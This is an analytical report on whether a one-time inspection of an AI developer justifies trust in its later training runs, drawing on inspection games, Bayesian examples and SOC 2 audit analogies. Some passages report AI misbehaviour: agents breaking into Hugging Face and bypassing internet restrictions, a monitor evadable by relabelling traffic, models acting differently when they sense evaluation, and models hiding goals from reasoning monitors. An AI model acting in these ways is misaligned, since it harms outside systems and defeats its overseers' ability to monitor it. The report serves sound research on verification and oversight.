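# Whether One-Time Inspection Can Justify Trust in an AI Developer's Later Training Runs

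## What is inspected, and what trust would mean

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and outsiders see little of how they do it. Verification of AI development tries to close that gap by having outsiders check whether a company's statements about its own work are true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists several things worth checking, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a company applied and the computing power it used. One way to check is a visit, in which an outside party examines a company's data centres, software and records, or watches a demonstration of them. This report examines what a visit that finds nothing wrong gives anyone reason to believe about a training run the company starts later.

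The question became practical in the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed using outside evaluators to verify that they do, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

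### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the best. "Developer" here means a company that trains frontier models.

A language model is a very large arithmetic function. It takes in text, cut into tokens (fragments of about a word), and outputs a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, and frontier models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts the weights. Before it starts, engineers gather text, computer code and images, remove duplicates and unwanted material, write the training program, and reserve a cluster of thousands of specialised chips with connections fast enough for them to share one computation.

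The first and usually longest stage is pretraining. The program feeds the model a stretch of data, compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with new stretches of data for weeks or months, over trillions of tokens.

Engineers measure the computational work of training, called compute, in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of training data. By that rule, a hypothetical model with 200 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

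6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run needs about 8.3 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for roughly five weeks. Chips and hours can be counted, so an outsider may be able to check a limit stated in FLOP.

Much of the training after pretraining is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks inside an environment. The environment is software that holds the task, the tools the model may use, and a grader that scores the outcome. For example, an environment might contain a broken program and forty tests, and the score would be the number of tests that pass after the model edits the program. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike in pretraining, the model runs commands while it trains, and if the environment has a security flaw, those commands can reach systems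 outside it. A reinforcement-learning run can therefore do damage before there is a finished model to test.

A training run is one continuous computation that produces or changes a model's weights. Pretraining is a run, and each later stretch of reinforcement learning is another. At intervals, the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers restart from checkpoints when hardware fails, test them to measure progress, and use them to start new runs. A dozen reinforcement-learning runs with different environments may all start from one pretrained checkpoint.

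Staff put promising checkpoints to work inside the company, writing code and running experiments, well before the public gets anything. By the account of Brundage and colleagues, a developer holds a whole portfolio at any moment: checkpoints, internal research models, previews for partners, variants for single customers. This is more than an untidiness for the inspector. In the summer of 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), pointed out that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. (Apollo tests models for a living and was working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. On the timing, though, it's hard to see how it could be wrong: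 a test at the end of development comes after everything that goes wrong in the middle.)

### What an inspector could look at

Training infrastructure includes everything that goes into a run, and the physical part is the easiest to picture. Inspectors could walk through a data centre, count the chips, and compare the building with its design documents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing this during construction, to rule out hidden rooms of undeclared chips, and leaving cameras to catch anyone who later tampers with or removes the chips.

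Inspectors can also examine software. Each run has training code, a configuration file of settings, and logs of how its error or score changed over time. The cluster has a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and records the assignments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-centre operators also keep a registry of workloads that outsiders can consult. Training data and reinforcement-learning environments are bulky, but an inspector can read samples of the data, or open an environment and check whether its grader rewards what the developer intended and whether its network access is closed.

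Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors read release checklists, decision records and logs of the concerns staff raised with their managers, then interview staff across several departments to learn how closely practice follows policy. Access of roughly this breadth is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI's list of what its outside assessors may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, though each assessor gets only what its evaluation needs.

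These objects provide different evidence about training runs. Inspectors can use a count of chips to put an upper limit on the size of any run in that building, but not to determine what the chips computed. An unedited training log gives a detailed history of one run but no information about runs that were never logged. Inspectors may learn about those from an engineer who is willing to talk.

Inspectors would examine the development process rather than just the weights because nobody can yet confidently infer a model's dispositions from its weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers find many properties of their models difficult to verify directly, and it judges current techniques for studying a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. In the board's view, the things outsiders can check now or soon are mostly about process: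 how much compute there is and where, what it is used for, where the training data came from, and whether the developer carried out the safety tests it had promised.

### Inspection, audit, demonstration, evaluation

People use these words loosely, and some of the disagreement about what outside scrutiny is worth comes from that.

Inspection is the broad term for any check in which outsiders examine a developer's sites, systems, records or staff to verify a claim, much as a health officer examines a restaurant kitchen.

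An audit is an inspection that follows stated criteria and ends in a stated conclusion. For example, an accountant examines a firm's books against accounting standards and signs an opinion on them. The criteria let a reader see what the auditor would have counted as a failure.

In a demonstration, the developer chooses what to show and when. A buyer who turns on the tap in a new building's show flat and sees water come out learns that the builder can install a working tap. The buyer has to find out some other way whether the builder installed one on the ninth floor. Similarly, a demonstration of a training cluster can establish that a safeguard exists and works in the case the developer chose to display.

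A model evaluation tests the model itself, whereas the other three examine something more like the factory that makes it. Evaluators give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, some looking for dangerous abilities and others for bad behaviour, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. (NPR also counts reviews of a company's safety protocols as evaluations, but this report treats them as inspections.) OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. An evaluation's result applies to the checkpoint tested, and perhaps not reliably even to that. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to make such results informative outside the specific settings of the test. The next training run will produce different weights,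 so an old evaluation is at best indirect evidence about them.

Assurance also differs in the time it covers. Point-in-time assurance is a conclusion about conditions on the day of inspection. For example, a car that passes its yearly roadworthiness test had working brakes when it was tested. Period assurance is a conclusion that controls worked throughout a stated period. A pharmacist can give this kind of assurance about a vaccine refrigerator whose sensor recorded the temperature every five minutes through March. Accountants who report on a company's data controls sell both kinds, one about the design of the controls at a given date and a more expensive one about their operation over some months.

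Most assurance in AI has been of the first kind. Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, found that outside assessments were one-off and that companies often updated their systems without letting the assessors examine them again. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, moved away from this. METR assessed companies and their most capable internal models, regardless of release plans, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. But period assurance also covers only the past. A perfect refrigerator log for March doesn't show what the temperature will be in April, and the training runs at issue here all come after the period inspected.

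### Three claims, and trust in one of them

The question "Can we trust this developer?" is too vague for any inspection to answer. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. The proposal addresses the risk that models covertly work against their developers, but it applies equally well to whether an inspection can justify trust in later training runs. A developer might want outsiders to believe any of three claims.

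The *limit claim* is that the developer stays under some ceiling on compute or capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes among its principles for legislation speed limits meant to keep AI systems from taking over the building of their own successors. The FLOP of a planned run can be calculated from its configuration before it begins, as in the example above, and checked against chip-hours while it proceeds. Capability, however, can be measured only once there is a checkpoint to test, and only as well as the tests can elicit it.

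The *procedure claim* is that the developer follows the safety procedures it has published or agreed to. A hypothetical rule might forbid any reinforcement-learning run from starting until someone outside the team has checked that its environments have no route to the internet. To verify compliance for one run, an inspector needs the record of the check and some reason to think the check happened as recorded. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a conclusion auditors might reach, that they "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which covers only that one deployment. Procedures can also include technical properties of a run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions the types of data in the training set and the amount of reinforcement learning as things a developer could make checkable.

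The *completeness claim* is that the developer has no undeclared runs. The other two claims concern correctness, or whether a declaration is true, so an inspector can check them by picking a declared run and examining it. An undeclared run has no entry to examine, so evidence of completeness has to come from outside the list of declared runs, by accounting for all the chips and all their hours. If a developer makes verifiable records of nearly all the significant work in a data centre, outsiders can infer that no large unverified run took place there. They can't infer anything from those records about a cluster the developer rents elsewhere.

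The limit claim depends on the completeness claim more than one would expect. Unlike "This run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP", the statement "We have trained nothing above 10²⁵ FLOP" covers every run, so a single omission can make it false. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), proving the broader statement would require verified records of every workload in the developer's data centres, with none contributing to an oversized run and with FLOP totals that add up to the full capacity of the chips.

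In this report, trust means justified confidence in one of these claims about one later run. The phrase "justified confidence" comes from Brundage and colleagues, who apply it to safe and secure development in general. This report uses it more narrowly because a general opinion of a company is a poor guide to any single claim. Two observers might both think it 95% likely that a developer's next run will stay below 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One has met the chief executive and liked her. The other has good evidence that the run will last a month and that the developer can obtain only 1,000 chips of the kind in the example above, which would need most of a year for a run of that size. Only the second observer's confidence is justified. It would still be justified if the chief executive turned out to be dishonest, but not if the developer received a large delivery of chips. Conversely, even an entirely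 honest developer can breach its own procedures because an employee was in a hurry.

Justification also depends on who holds the evidence. Most people who need to decide whether to believe a developer will never see a log file. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company keeps some of this material from the public because parts of it could help malicious actors and other parts, such as compute and training information, are commercially sensitive. The public must therefore rely on the inspector's conclusion, and its confidence is justified only as far as it has good reason to think the inspector was competent, was independent, and saw what mattered.

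On the day of the inspection, the later run does not exist yet, so it has no log or checkpoints and possibly no configuration file. The inspectors' findings can bear on it only through what carries over from one run to the next: the chips, the code, the staff, the rules and the habit of following them.

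## The argument from one inspection to later training runs

Suppose that inspectors visit an invented developer in March to check the hypothetical rule from the previous section, the outside sign-off that a reinforcement-learning run's environments have no route to the internet. The inspectors read the sign-off records of twenty runs, try to reach the internet from inside several environments, fail, and report that the developer follows its rule. In September the developer starts a new run. Anyone who cites the March report as a reason to believe that the September run complies needs five premises:

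1. The inspection measured what it claimed to measure.
2. The inspectors saw everything relevant.
3. Nothing material has changed since.
4. The developer acts the same way when nobody is watching.
5. The property the inspectors found belongs to the infrastructure, so each run on that infrastructure has it too.

If one of these fails, the September run may still comply. The March report just stops being a reason to think so.

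### Measurement and coverage

Inspectors can test network access directly by sending traffic out of an environment and seeing whether it arrives. The sign-off is harder to test, because inspectors can find a signature in the record even if the person was in a hurry and signed without looking.

Direct tests can mislead too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so anyone could route an agent's traffic around the monitor by changing one setting. An inspector who tested the monitor only on correctly labelled traffic would have correctly found that it worked on that traffic, but would have missed the flaw.

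The inspectors could test the sign-off safeguard by planting faults. With management's agreement, they could slip ten environments with open connections into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. This would give them a catch rate, which they can't get from signatures alone.

Coverage is easiest to establish on a cluster where every job has to pass through one scheduler. The inspectors can then draw their sample from the scheduler's records rather than from a list the developer prepared, and the twenty runs can represent the rest. But a developer has many models and sometimes many clusters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one elsewhere. The finding is true of the audited system and misleads only when someone treats it as representative of the others.

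Runs that the developer hides are a harder problem. In the 1980s Iraq pursued an undeclared nuclear programme while inspectors were checking its declared sites. Brundage and colleagues judge that even an audit lasting months, with staff interviews and records of how the company allocated its compute, could not detect undisclosed training runs. They expect auditors to catch the major ones only with several years of access and a proper reconciliation of chips and the hours they were used. They thought this might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

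### What happens after the inspectors leave

Some of what the inspectors saw in March will probably still be true in September. Brundage and colleagues count governance, safety culture and incident response among the parts of a company that change slowly, and propose that auditors review them only once or twice a year. They also warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Charnock and colleagues argue that reviews of fixed length cannot provide lasting assurance, because developers keep deploying new models internally, giving them more tools and changing how they monitor them.

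One fix is for the March report to list the facts it depends on, such as the version of the network filter and the team responsible for sign-off, and to lapse when any of them changes. Brundage and colleagues propose something like this, called "live certification", but admit that nobody has yet agreed how large a change should count. Charnock and colleagues, discussing reviews triggered by events, point out that many of the triggers are visible only inside the company. Without automatic monitoring, outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer to tell them that the report has lapsed.

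Even if nobody changes anything, the September run may differ from the ones the inspectors saw. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton compares two inferences of the same form. A chemist can infer the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples, but can't do the same for wax, because "wax" is a generic name for a family of substances. On Norton's view, the bismuth inference works because of a fact about chemistry, that most elements have uniform melting points, and no general rule of induction distinguishes it from the wax inference.

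For some properties, a fact about the training infrastructure gives inspectors reason to expect the next run to resemble the last twenty. If a filter at the edge of the cluster blocks all outgoing traffic, it blocks traffic from every job, so inspectors don't need to know much about each one. For other properties, runs may differ even though all are called "reinforcement-learning runs", just as substances called "wax" have different melting points. Anthropic reviews its environments for ones that might teach a model to seek power, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the company has not quantified how well its review process works, and some problematic environments got through to training. An inspector can confirm in March that the reviews take place, but the environments used in September will be a different batch.

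One inspection of the filter is somewhat weaker evidence about later runs than it looks. "No route to the internet" means in practice that neither the inspectors nor the models so far have found one, and a more capable model may be better at looking. OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing before they broke into Hugging Face. To extend the finding to a new run, inspectors would have to identify the mechanism that blocks the traffic, confirm that it covers the new run with the same settings, and test it against a model about as capable as the one that will train there.

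### Conduct when nobody is watching

The best argument that a developer behaves the same after the inspectors leave is that behaving differently for them would require many engineers to play along, and any of them might talk. Software also helps, because a scheduler that blocks unsigned runs does so whether or not anyone is watching.

Game theory gives the opposing case. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses a contest between an inspector with a limited number of visits and an inspectee who can count them. The inspector catches a violation only by visiting in the period when it happens. Take the simplest version, with one visit, at most one violation, and a penalty for getting caught as large as the reward for getting away with it. If both sides play as well as they can over n periods, von Stengel's formula gives the violator an expected gain of

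(n − 1) / (n + 1)

of the full reward. With twelve monthly periods that is 11/13, or about 85% of what the violator would gain if there were no inspector at all.

That figure assumes a visit at a random time. If the inspector publicly commits to the random schedule, the inspectee does best to obey the rules until the visit, after which it can violate them freely. A one-time inspection therefore does not deter violations in the training runs at issue, which all start after it.

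Real visits are usually easier to prepare for than the ones von Stengel models. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer who knows the date can curate documents and influence what staff do, and that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Random spot checks address some of this, though Charnock and colleagues doubt that surprise adds much when the evidence is hard to manipulate in advance. Scheduler logs that nobody can edit, for example, are about as useful with a month's notice as without any.

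### A worked example

With some invented numbers one can see how much these weaknesses cost. Before the visit, an outsider thinks it 80% likely that the developer complies with its rule. Inspectors can make two kinds of error, as in the imperfect inspection games that *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes: they can raise a false alarm or miss a violation. Say that a complying developer gets a clean report 95% of the time and a non-complying one 30% of the time. After a clean report, Bayes' rule gives a probability of compliance of

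(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 92.7%

The clean report raises the outsider's belief from 80% to 92.7%, an increase of 12.7 percentage points. A bad report would have changed it far more, lowering it to about 22%.

Now suppose that each month brings a 10% chance of a material change, and that such a change makes the March findings worthless, returning belief to 80%. The chance that no change has happened after t months is 0.9 to the power t, so belief is

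0.80 + 0.127 × 0.9ᵗ

The gain shrinks to 6.7 points after six months and 3.6 after twelve, halving about every six and a half months. *The Verification Tax* (2026) describes a related "verification half-life" for audits of whether an AI system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The time until such an audit expires is the verified margin divided by the speed at which the error drifts, and it ranges from months in medical AI to hours in financial trading. Those audits don't measure compliance with a safety rule, so only the idea of an expiry time applies here, and the 10% used here remains a guess.

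The outsider could hope for better inspectors or a developer that changes less. The table shows how many percentage points of the gain from a clean report remain after twelve months, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%.

| Chance of catching non-compliance | 2% monthly chance of change | 10% monthly | 20% monthly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 10.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 13.7 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
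| 100% | 15.7 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Whether better detection or a slower rate of change matters more depends on when the run starts. Better detection multiplies the gain by the same factor at every date, and its benefit is limited because an outsider who starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points. The effect of the rate of change compounds over time. For a run three months after the visit, perfect inspectors would leave a gain of 14.6 points, while halving the monthly chance of change to 5% would leave 10.9. After a year, the figures are 5.6 and 6.9. The two improvements break even a little after eight months. It therefore makes sense to pay for a more thorough inspection if the run starts next week, whereas for next year's runs it makes sense to pay for some way of learning about changes.

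Learning about changes helps because, in this example, the outsider's confidence falls mostly because they don't know whether a material change has occurred. An outsider who could see that there had been none would still be at 92.7% in September, and one who saw a change would go straight back to 80%.

Two of the assumptions favor the inspection. A change, such as abolishing the sign-off team, might leave the developer less likely to comply than it was before the inspection. The 30% figure also assumes that a non-complying developer can't do much to prepare. In a demonstration, where the developer picks what to show, a non-complying developer might look clean 95% of the time, as often as a complying one. The outsider would then learn nothing from the demonstration and stay at 80%.

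### Character and a choice not yet made

Some of the inspectors' evidence is about people, such as that the staff kept good records, answered awkward questions and didn't seem coached. Character changes more slowly than a configuration file, so this evidence may stay relevant for longer. But it can't settle how the developer will conduct the September run, because that depends on a decision nobody has made yet, under pressures that may not have existed in March.

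In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) distinguish two versions of this problem. They discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both versions also apply to a company. In the first, which they call type shift, the actor's character changes. Standard models of signalling treat a sender's hidden characteristics as fixed, but real decision-makers leave or change their minds, as when a developer replaces its head of training after an inspection.

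In the other version, power shift, the actor's character stays the same while the temptation to cheat grows. An actor that always meant to cheat could feign restraint, wait until it has enough to gain from cheating, and then renege. Honest developers face a milder form of this problem. Following the sign-off rule through twenty routine runs delays each one by a day or two. If a rival is about to release a better model and the reviewers want three more weeks, the twenty earlier sign-offs are weak evidence of what the managers will do, because the managers never had much to gain from skipping one.

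Inspectors could look for better evidence of the developer's character by asking for cases where following the rule was expensive, such as a run it delayed or cancelled because the environments failed the check. Alternatively, the developer could make breaking its commitment difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". For this rule, it might use a scheduler that can't launch a run without a cryptographic key held by an outsider.

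Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of relying on the weather not to turn suddenly cold. Trusting a person involves accepting that they are free to let you down, and the philosopher Annette Baier, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Reliance on a network filter can only be disappointed, and the March inspection can support that reliance without anyone forming a view of the managers. The inspection can't do the same for decisions the managers will make unobserved, where outsiders need something closer to trust in Baier's sense.

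More inspection wouldn't exactly supply that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust suggests that, beyond some threshold, the more we monitor people, the less we trust them. That seems right, but it isn't a problem here, because outsiders who want justified confidence in a training run should be happy to need less trust in the people running it.

### What agreeing to an inspection shows

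Perhaps the developer's consent is itself evidence. Someone with something to hide, the thought goes, would have refused.

In signalling theory, an action reveals something hidden about the sender if it costs more for the kind of sender who lacks the good quality. Hosting inspectors costs everyone staff time and some risk to trade secrets. A dishonest developer has an extra cost, the chance of getting caught. Let B be the benefit of a clean report, c the cost of hosting, d the chance that inspectors catch a dishonest developer, and L the loss if they do. The dishonest developer gains by agreeing when

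(1 − d) × B > c + d × L

Suppose, for illustration, that B is $100 million, c is $10 million and d is 70%. If exposure costs $20 million, the left side is $30 million and the right side is $24 million, so a dishonest developer agrees. If exposure costs $50 million, the right side rises to $45 million and the dishonest developer refuses, while an honest developer with a 5% risk of a false alarm still agrees. Agreeing is therefore evidence of honesty only in the second case. For a demonstration, d is close to zero and a dishonest developer agrees whatever exposure would cost, so a developer's eagerness to give one is not evidence of honesty.

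Refusing can also become expensive once every competitor has agreed. Suppose the suspicion it raises would cost the developer $20 million. Adding that to the left side brings it to 50, and the dishonest developer agrees even at the higher penalty. Game theorists call this pooling, where good and bad senders send the same signal, so it carries no information. Something like it may be happening with embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, that OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. If each announcement makes refusing more awkward, the later ones are weaker evidence about the companies making them.

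A developer's consent to inspection and its clean report may not be independent evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings. In the worked example, if all complying developers agree to an inspection but half of the non-complying ones refuse, all of whom would have failed, consent alone raises belief in compliance from 80% to 88.9%. But 60% of the remaining non-complying developers get a clean report, compared with 30% of the whole non-complying group if all were inspected. After the clean report, belief is 92.7%, the same as if inspection were compulsory, so in this case consent adds no evidence beyond the clean report.

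A cost that continues after the inspection would give some further reason to trust later training runs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes costs that the sender of a signal commits from the start from "installment costs", which fall due later, and lists sustained verification of AI systems as an example of the latter. A developer that has agreed to standing access, rather than a single visit, must still admit inspectors during later runs or visibly turn them away.

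### Three invented developers

Halden is honest and has only a 1% chance of making a material change in any month. A year after a clean report, an outsider can still be 91.2% confident that it complies. An annual inspection of its procedures looks sensible for a company like this.

Orrin is just as honest but reorganises often, with a 30% chance of a material change each month. The outsider's belief that Orrin complies falls to 84.4% after three months and to 81.5%, nearly the prior, after six. Orrin may well comply the whole time, but the outsider can't infer from its staff's sincerity in March whether a new sign-off team has learned the procedure. Prompt notice of each change, with a quick check of what changed, would do more to maintain trust in Orrin than a longer visit.

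Pell complies only while someone is watching. On the day of the visit, its environments have no route to the internet and its records are in order, so it gets a clean report as often as Halden does. The worked example excluded developers like Pell by assuming that non-complying developers usually fail. Suppose instead that the outsider splits the 20% prior chance of non-compliance evenly, with 10% for a careless developer who passes 30% of the time and 10% for Pell, who passes 95% of the time. After a clean report, the chance that the developer complies when unobserved is 85.9%, a gain of 5.9 points compared with 12.7 in the earlier example. The chance that it is careless falls from 10% to 3.4%, while the chance that it is Pell rises from 10% to 10.7%.

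Better inspectors would hardly help with this. Even if they caught every careless developer, a clean report would raise belief to only 88.9%, and all the remaining doubt would be about Pell. To tell Pell from Halden, outsiders need evidence from a week when the developer expected no visitors.

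## What a single inspection can establish

In the worked example, every finding had the same 10% monthly chance of going out of date. Actual findings go out of date at very different rates, and some stay accurate through the training runs that follow an inspection.

### How long a finding lasts

Suppose inspectors find that an invented data centre can draw at most 15 megawatts, and that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. The site can then run 10,000 chips. If these are the chips from the earlier example, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a six-month run there can't exceed about

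10,000 × (1.57 × 10⁷ seconds) × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

To get more power, the developer would need a bigger grid connection or generators outside, which usually takes months and is hard to hide. Outsiders can therefore rely on the 15-megawatt figure and the building's layout for some time after the inspection. The ceiling in FLOP is less durable, because chips that do twice as much arithmetic per watt would double it without more power. It also applies only to this site.

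Arms-control inspectors have long verified the destruction of weapons, and a single inspection could similarly establish that 1,000 particular chips have been destroyed. That finding would remain true because the destruction is irreversible. But a count of all the chips a developer owns becomes outdated when the developer buys more.

Governance and staffing usually change slowly, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose yearly or half-yearly reviews for governance. But a developer that wanted to could disband its sign-off team in an afternoon, while it couldn't double its power supply that quickly. This difference hardly matters for Halden, which is honest. Pell complies only while someone is watching, so outsiders should count only on what Pell can't change quickly.

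Engineers can change code, configuration and the mix of training data within hours, sometimes by editing one line. For example, many developers read a model's written reasoning to look for signs of bad intent. Charnock and colleagues note that a configuration error can let this reasoning affect the reward, which gives the model an incentive to be less open. An inspector who reads the configuration file in March can rule out the error for the runs that use that file, but not for a September run that has its own.

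Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring that logs every change to the fastest-changing things, such as the configuration of a deployed system. They put training runs between these and slower-changing things, with reviews triggered by events. On that schedule, a new run is a reason for a new review, however recent the last one was.

### Runs that have already finished

A finished training run can't change, so a competent audit of its records doesn't go out of date. If auditors establish in October that a run in June used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that will still be true in ten years. Later auditors might still return to the same records with better methods or new questions.

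The records can show things that the finished model doesn't. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators test mid-run checkpoints, because some bad behaviour increases during training and then disappears from view. For instance, a model may learn to pursue a hidden goal and later stop mentioning it in its reasoning. During one stretch of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. An auditor could measure that rise months later from the saved checkpoints, but not from the last one alone.

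Inspecting the records of a training run works only if the developer kept them and nobody has altered them. Brundage and colleagues suggest using cryptographic commitments to detect alterations. During the run, the developer could calculate a short string of characters from each file and give the strings to an outsider. If anyone edits a file afterwards, its recalculated string will no longer match the outsider's copy. Matching strings don't show that the files were accurate when they were made, or that the developer made files for every run.

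In March the developer can't prove that its September run will comply, but it can promise to keep records that would let auditors establish in November, once the run is finished, whether it did. This promise is much easier to check. However, the audit comes after the fact, so if a model in training attacks someone else's systems in September, the auditors can only explain what happened.

### Demonstrations and SOC 2 reports

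A demonstration proves only that a developer can do something. Inspectors who watch the scheduler reject a training run that lacks a sign-off would see the same thing if engineers could switch enforcement off when they were busy.

Knowing what a developer can do is still useful, because one that has shown it can total a run's FLOP within an hour can't later claim that the figure is impossible to produce. Charnock and colleagues also recommend step-by-step demonstrations by staff because they help evaluators design better tests. Preparing for an inspection seems to be the best use of a demonstration.

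Accountants have a precise version of the distinction between being able to do something and doing it. Companies hand sensitive data to outside firms, such as payroll processors and cloud providers, and want to know whether those firms protect it. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the firm's controls, meaning the procedures and technical safeguards it uses. As the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) explains, there are two types:

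- In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the firm has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. Suitably designed controls are able to meet the criteria if they operate effectively.
- A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls did operate effectively, along with the accountant's tests and their results.

A Type 1 SOC report applies to a specified date, whereas the opinion in a Type 2 report covers the controls "throughout the specified period" (Department of Labor, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). That period is usually 6 to 12 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022).

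For a Type 1 report, the auditor looks at a single instance of a control, according to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*. For a Type 2 report, the auditor draws random samples from across the period, and the audited firm does not choose them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of sampling employees who left during the period and confirming that the firm revoked their access. A firm that revokes access half the time has an even chance of passing a test of one departure, but almost no chance of passing a test of twenty.

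A Type 2 report on the hypothetical sign-off rule might cover March to August. The auditor would draw some runs at random from the list of all reinforcement-learning runs started in those months and check that each had a sign-off dated before it began. Provided the developer couldn't backdate the sign-offs, outsiders would learn whether it followed its rule in weeks when nobody was visiting, which is the evidence they lacked about Pell.

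Some weaknesses of SOC 2 reports would carry over to inspections of AI developers. A firm's management decides which services a report covers and for what period, and the Journal of Accountancy notes that there is no generally accepted minimum period. Management also confirms in writing that it has given the auditor complete information. An AI developer could choose a quiet quarter or leave a cluster out of scope. The scope of existing reports is already easy to misread. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* advertises a Type 2 report on its ChatGPT products, and its *Security Measures* commits the company to yearly outside audits of its security practices. Customers deciding whether to upload their files have reason to care about these, but they aren't evidence about how OpenAI conducts its training runs.

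Neither a Type 1 nor a Type 2 report covers the future. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an auditor examined one of METR's own computing platforms and found its controls suitably designed as of August 1, 2025. The auditor added that projecting this conclusion forward was risky, because conditions might change or compliance "may deteriorate". A Type 2 report on the technology company OneMeta contains almost the same warning, which also applies to how well the controls operate. Customers still rely on such reports for the coming months, and this is reasonable. A firm that followed its procedures for a year without knowing which days the auditor would sample has shown something like a habit, and if it expects another report next year, it has a reason to keep following them.

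### Four levels of assurance

SOC 2 auditors mostly assume that the firm is honest. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for AI audits, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), in which higher levels assume less. The costs in the table are loose estimates, which they call highly uncertain, and the readiness dates are what they expected as of January 2026. "API" in the table means the interface through which outside software sends queries to a model.

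| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several model versions; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
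| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of how compute was allocated; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, data and relevant staff; detailed compute accounting; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
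| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; tests of the hardware; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

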